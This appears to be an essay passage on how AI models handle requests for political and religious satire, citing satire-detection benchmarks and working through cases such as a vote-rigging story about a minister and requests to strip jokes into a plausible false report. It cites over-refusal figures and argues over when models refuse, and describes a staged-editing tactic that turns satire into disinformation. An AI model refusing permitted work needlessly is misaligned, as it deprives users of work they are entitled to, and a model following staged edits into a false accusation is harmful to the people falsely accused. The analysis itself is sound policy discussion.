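Current models understand satire much better than these programs did, at least when they have the whole article. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol to explain 100 articles from the Betoota Advocate. Another AI model graded the explanations, with averages between 4.9 and 5 out of 5. The two models were a little worse at identifying the real event or person behind the joke, scoring between 4.1 and 4.5. Both models were told in advance that the articles were satire, though, and the grader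 had no answer key. Much smaller models often repeated the invented events as fact.

Satire is harder to spot in single sentences, even for people. In *SeLeRoSa* (Smădu, Iuga and colleagues, 2025), six students labelled nearly 14,000 Romanian sentences from satirical and ordinary news articles and agreed with one another only 71% of the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sentences from the same collection. On a 100-point measure that penalises both missed satire and false alarms, GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 and GPT-6 Luna 68.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on a harder set that mixed Romanian with other languages.

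The researchers had replaced the names of people and places with tags, so the models couldn't use familiar names as clues. The tasks and languages also differ too much to measure how much harder a joke is to recognize when someone copies out one sentence. But a stranger who sees a screenshot may lack the context that an assistant always has for the joke in its own story, so the assistant should check each sentence without relying on the rest.

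### A minister and 40,000 postal votes

Suppose a user asks for a 300-word story, in the style of a news agency, about a real interior minister who rigs an election by hiding postal votes. An invented minister, Tilda Vorn of Maravia, stands in for her here. The minister is powerful and well known, which counts in favour of writing the story. But the plot is believable because it needs only a few officials and a locked room, and readers are used to trusting news agency prose.

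The permissive answer is to write the report as asked. Governments sometimes bend election rules, and mocking them for it is an old and useful kind of satire. It is also hard to show that one invented article would cause any particular harm. The Future of Free Speech accepts that an assistant can answer a factual question with the most reliable information available, but argues that a company needs a stronger justification for refusing to write something a user could post.

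In practice, models often refuse at that point. When The Future of Free Speech tested eight models in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered all 24 requests for arguments on contested subjects. But when asked for 40 Facebook posts, GPT-5 wrote only 68% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 only 58%, while Grok 4 wrote them all. The requests weren't for satire, and the researchers tried each one only once per model.

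The cautious answer is to decline the report and offer something that doesn't look like news. DisElect, a British study, classed very similar requests as malicious, including one for a news article about an MP under investigation. A false report of fraud could make people doubt a fair result, and a correction published after polling day might not undo that.

A better reply than either is to keep the agency style, put a joke in every sentence, and tell the user about the change. This restricts the user less than a refusal would, so it fits the think tank's own standard, and it makes the story much harder to pass off as news. The user probably has an opening like this in mind:

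> Interior Minister Tilda Vorn ordered officials to hold back 40,000 postal votes until the deadline had passed, according to documents seen by the Maravia Press Agency. Most of the votes came from northern districts that the opposition won easily four years ago. A ministry spokesman denied any fraud and said that two officials who had objected were now working elsewhere.

In the full draft, the joke comes in the sixth sentence, when the ministry explains that it had sent the ballots to a spa to recover from their journey. Anyone who copies only the opening leaves the spa behind. The assistant could write this instead:

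> Interior Minister Tilda Vorn secretly gave the vote to 40,000 traffic cones, according to documents seen by the Maravia Press Agency. The cones, which have stood beside the same unfinished bridge since 2019, backed the government by 39,998 votes to two. A ministry spokesman denied any fraud and said the two cones that voted for the opposition were now working elsewhere.

The reporter still notices nothing odd, and no sentence makes sense without the cones. Each sentence also adds to the joke, which matters because a silly word that is merely repeated soon gets tiresome. The story now criticises a government that can't finish a bridge and punishes anyone who votes against it.

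The user does lose something. Deadpan satire lets readers take a story seriously for a while, then makes them realise what they have been agreeing with. Rubin and colleagues describe satire as text that fits two different readings, and much of the fun is in the sudden switch from one to the other. A reader who meets the cones in the first sentence never takes the story seriously, so there is no switch. The original also accused Vorn of something a minister might really do, so the version with the cones criticises her less harshly.

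But professional satirists often give up some of that delay. According to *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (West and Horvitz, 2019), writers of satire like *The Onion*'s usually start with the headline and write the story only if the headline is funny by itself. Rubin and colleagues noticed that satirical articles tend to repeat the headline's material in their first line. Readers know the joke almost from the start and still enjoy the deadpan delivery. The agency's reporter is still what Gupta and colleagues call a "Naif", a narrator who earnestly reports something without seeing what is wrong with it.

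If the user needs to delay the joke, the assistant could offer another form. The diary of a postal vote locked in a ministry basement could stay solemn for a whole page, and hardly a line of it would pass for a news report. If the user turns that down too and insists on the original opening, the assistant should decline to write it about a real minister. A writer for a well-known satirical site has a stronger case for that opening, because the site's readers expect jokes. But the assistant usually can't verify who is asking, and a professional satirist has little need for help with three plain sentences.

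Someone can still tell a friend that the minister faked 40,000 votes and leave out the cones, and no revision can prevent that.

### An official nobody has heard of

Next, the user wants the same report about a real returning officer, the person who runs the count, in a town of 9,000 people.

She holds public power too, and local government needs satire as much as national government does. Assistants that refused to joke about minor officials would be protecting the people journalists watch least. Protecting a reputation is a recognised reason to limit speech, but the treaty requires the limit to be necessary. A supporter of the permissive answer could say that the cones already make the story impossible to believe, so the assistant has no reason to leave out her name.

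The argument for caution is that a fraud accusation can harm somebody like her. After the 2020 US presidential election, Rudy Giuliani and others falsely accused two Atlanta vote counters, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of fraud. Strangers threatened both women, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $148 million. Giuliani wasn't joking, so the case doesn't show how often satire leads to harassment. But someone who copied the original report without its context would be making the same kind of accusation.

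It would also be harder to disprove than one about Vorn. Newspapers seldom write about returning officers in small towns, so a lack of coverage would prove little. She has no press office, and someone who searches for her name might find little except the satire.

The cones help her less than they help Vorn. Her neighbours won't believe that cones voted, but they may well assume she did something to deserve the article. The story suggests fraud, and they know too little about her work to tell what the satirist is criticising.

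The more cautious choice, leaving out her name, is better supported. The assistant should write the cone story about an invented officer, or about the election office as a whole, and explain why it left her out. The user would still get nearly everything they could want from the satire, unless they wanted to attack her personally.

If she has done something in public that deserves mockery, the assistant can name her and exaggerate what she did. Suppose she closed a polling station for lunch on election day. A story in which she opens it for only eleven minutes, during the cup final, would criticise a decision she really made. The assistant should first try to confirm the closure, because the user might have invented it, and readers would find it the most believable part of the story.

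### A plot blamed on an ethnic or religious group

Another user likes the cones but wants the country's Muslims to be behind them, as part of a secret plan to take over parliament.

Absurdity no longer makes the story safe. Readers won't believe in the cones, but some already believe that Muslims are plotting to take over, and the story repeats that claim without doubt or irony. It also can't hold anyone to account, as satire about a cabinet's decisions can, because most members of a religion have never met one another.

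The permissive answer draws on Article 20(2) of the same treaty, which prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide to applying that rule, lists six things to consider before treating speech as a crime: context, the speaker's status, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of harm. A silly story that one unknown user shows to a few friends would probably fall well short of criminal incitement. The Future of Free Speech also complains that AI companies' rules on hateful content are often so vague that they cover lawful speech.

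That argument shows that a government shouldn't prosecute the user. It is a weaker reason for an assistant to write the story, because the six-part test decides what counts as a crime. The Rabat Plan also recognises speech that breaks no law but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect for others. The history of the *Protocols* is the best evidence for caution. Joly's satire became propaganda only after the forger replaced its villain with the Jews, and this user has asked the assistant to take that step from the start.

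The assistant should decline this plot, which casts Muslims as the villains, and suggest a different villain, such as the national association of dentists. If the story is just as funny with dentists, the user loses nothing by the change, and if it is less funny, the original joke probably depended on what readers already thought about Muslims.

However, the dentist test would reject some good satire. Suppose a user asks for the minutes of a meeting of the Elders of Zion, the imaginary plotters in the *Protocols*, at which nobody can agree on lunch and world domination is postponed until next month. The story wouldn't work with dentists, because it makes fun of the forgery and the people who believe it. An assistant should write it but keep the Elders hopeless at everything, because the story becomes more like the original if their plot starts to succeed.

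Satire of religious institutions and their leaders differs from satire of believers in general. An assistant can treat a bishop who spends the roof fund on a yacht much as it treats a government minister, and should be as careful about inventing a theft that readers could believe.

### Taking the jokes out

Finally, the user comes back with the finished story about Vorn and the cones and asks the assistant to cut the jokes and the satire notice.

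West and Horvitz turned this kind of edit into an online game called Unfun.me. Players changed as few words as possible in *Onion* headlines to try to convince other players that the headlines were real. One of the headlines was "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder", which sounds like celebrity news if "God" is changed to "Bob Dylan". A third of the edits changed only one word.

Many of the edits failed. Of the 1,806 edited headlines with at least two ratings, 36% were taken for serious news by most of their raters and 32% for satire, while the rest split raters evenly. Some headlines were so absurd that even large changes couldn't remove the humour. When players succeeded by replacing a single phrase, that phrase was a noun phrase 89% of the time.

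"Traffic cones" is a noun phrase too. If somebody changes it to "dead people", the first sentence about Vorn becomes a believable accusation of fraud. The third sentence is harder to make believable this way, since dead people who voted for the opposition can't now be working elsewhere. Jokes that build on one another therefore seem to protect against such edits better than one joke repeated, though West and Horvitz studied only headlines.

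Software can attempt the same edit. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) compared language models with people at turning satirical headlines into serious ones. It also tried a simpler program that replaced unlikely words with likelier ones, on the theory that humour depends on surprise. The reverse edit can be just as small. For *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (2019), Hossain, Krumm and Gamon collected 15,095 edited versions of real headlines, which crowdsourced editors had tried to make funny, usually by replacing one word.

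A user can have decent reasons to want the jokes removed. A humour researcher needs pairs of serious and satirical texts, a teacher might ask pupils to guess which of two reports is real, and an editor may just think the jokes are bad. The user can also delete the notice without help.

But the finished edit would be a false report that a real minister rigged an election, without the features that platforms and fact-checkers use to recognise satire. Schenk (2019), in *On The Difference Between Fake News and Satire*, recalls that Lead Stories at first cared little about how or why a story was false, but later needed a separate policy for satire. According to *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019), social media companies had flagged legitimate satire as misinformation several times. Facebook added a satire category for known satirical publications and for posts that "a reasonable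 person would understand" as irony or humour with a social message. Without its jokes, the report about the minister could qualify only if a known satirical publication posted it.

The assistant should decline to turn the story about the real minister into a plausible report. This cautious answer is much better supported, because nearly everyone with an honest purpose can use something else. The assistant can write a serious version about the fictional Vorn for the teacher and the researcher, and better jokes for the editor. It can also delete the notice from the cone story if the user wants, because the cone in every sentence still makes it recognizable as satire.

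A user may also make the request in stages, asking the assistant to drop the notice, then shorten the part about the bridge, then find a less silly word than "cones". Each change looks like ordinary editing, so the assistant should compare each new version with the first one. Once "traffic cones" has become "voters who had died", the minister is back in a believable fraud story.
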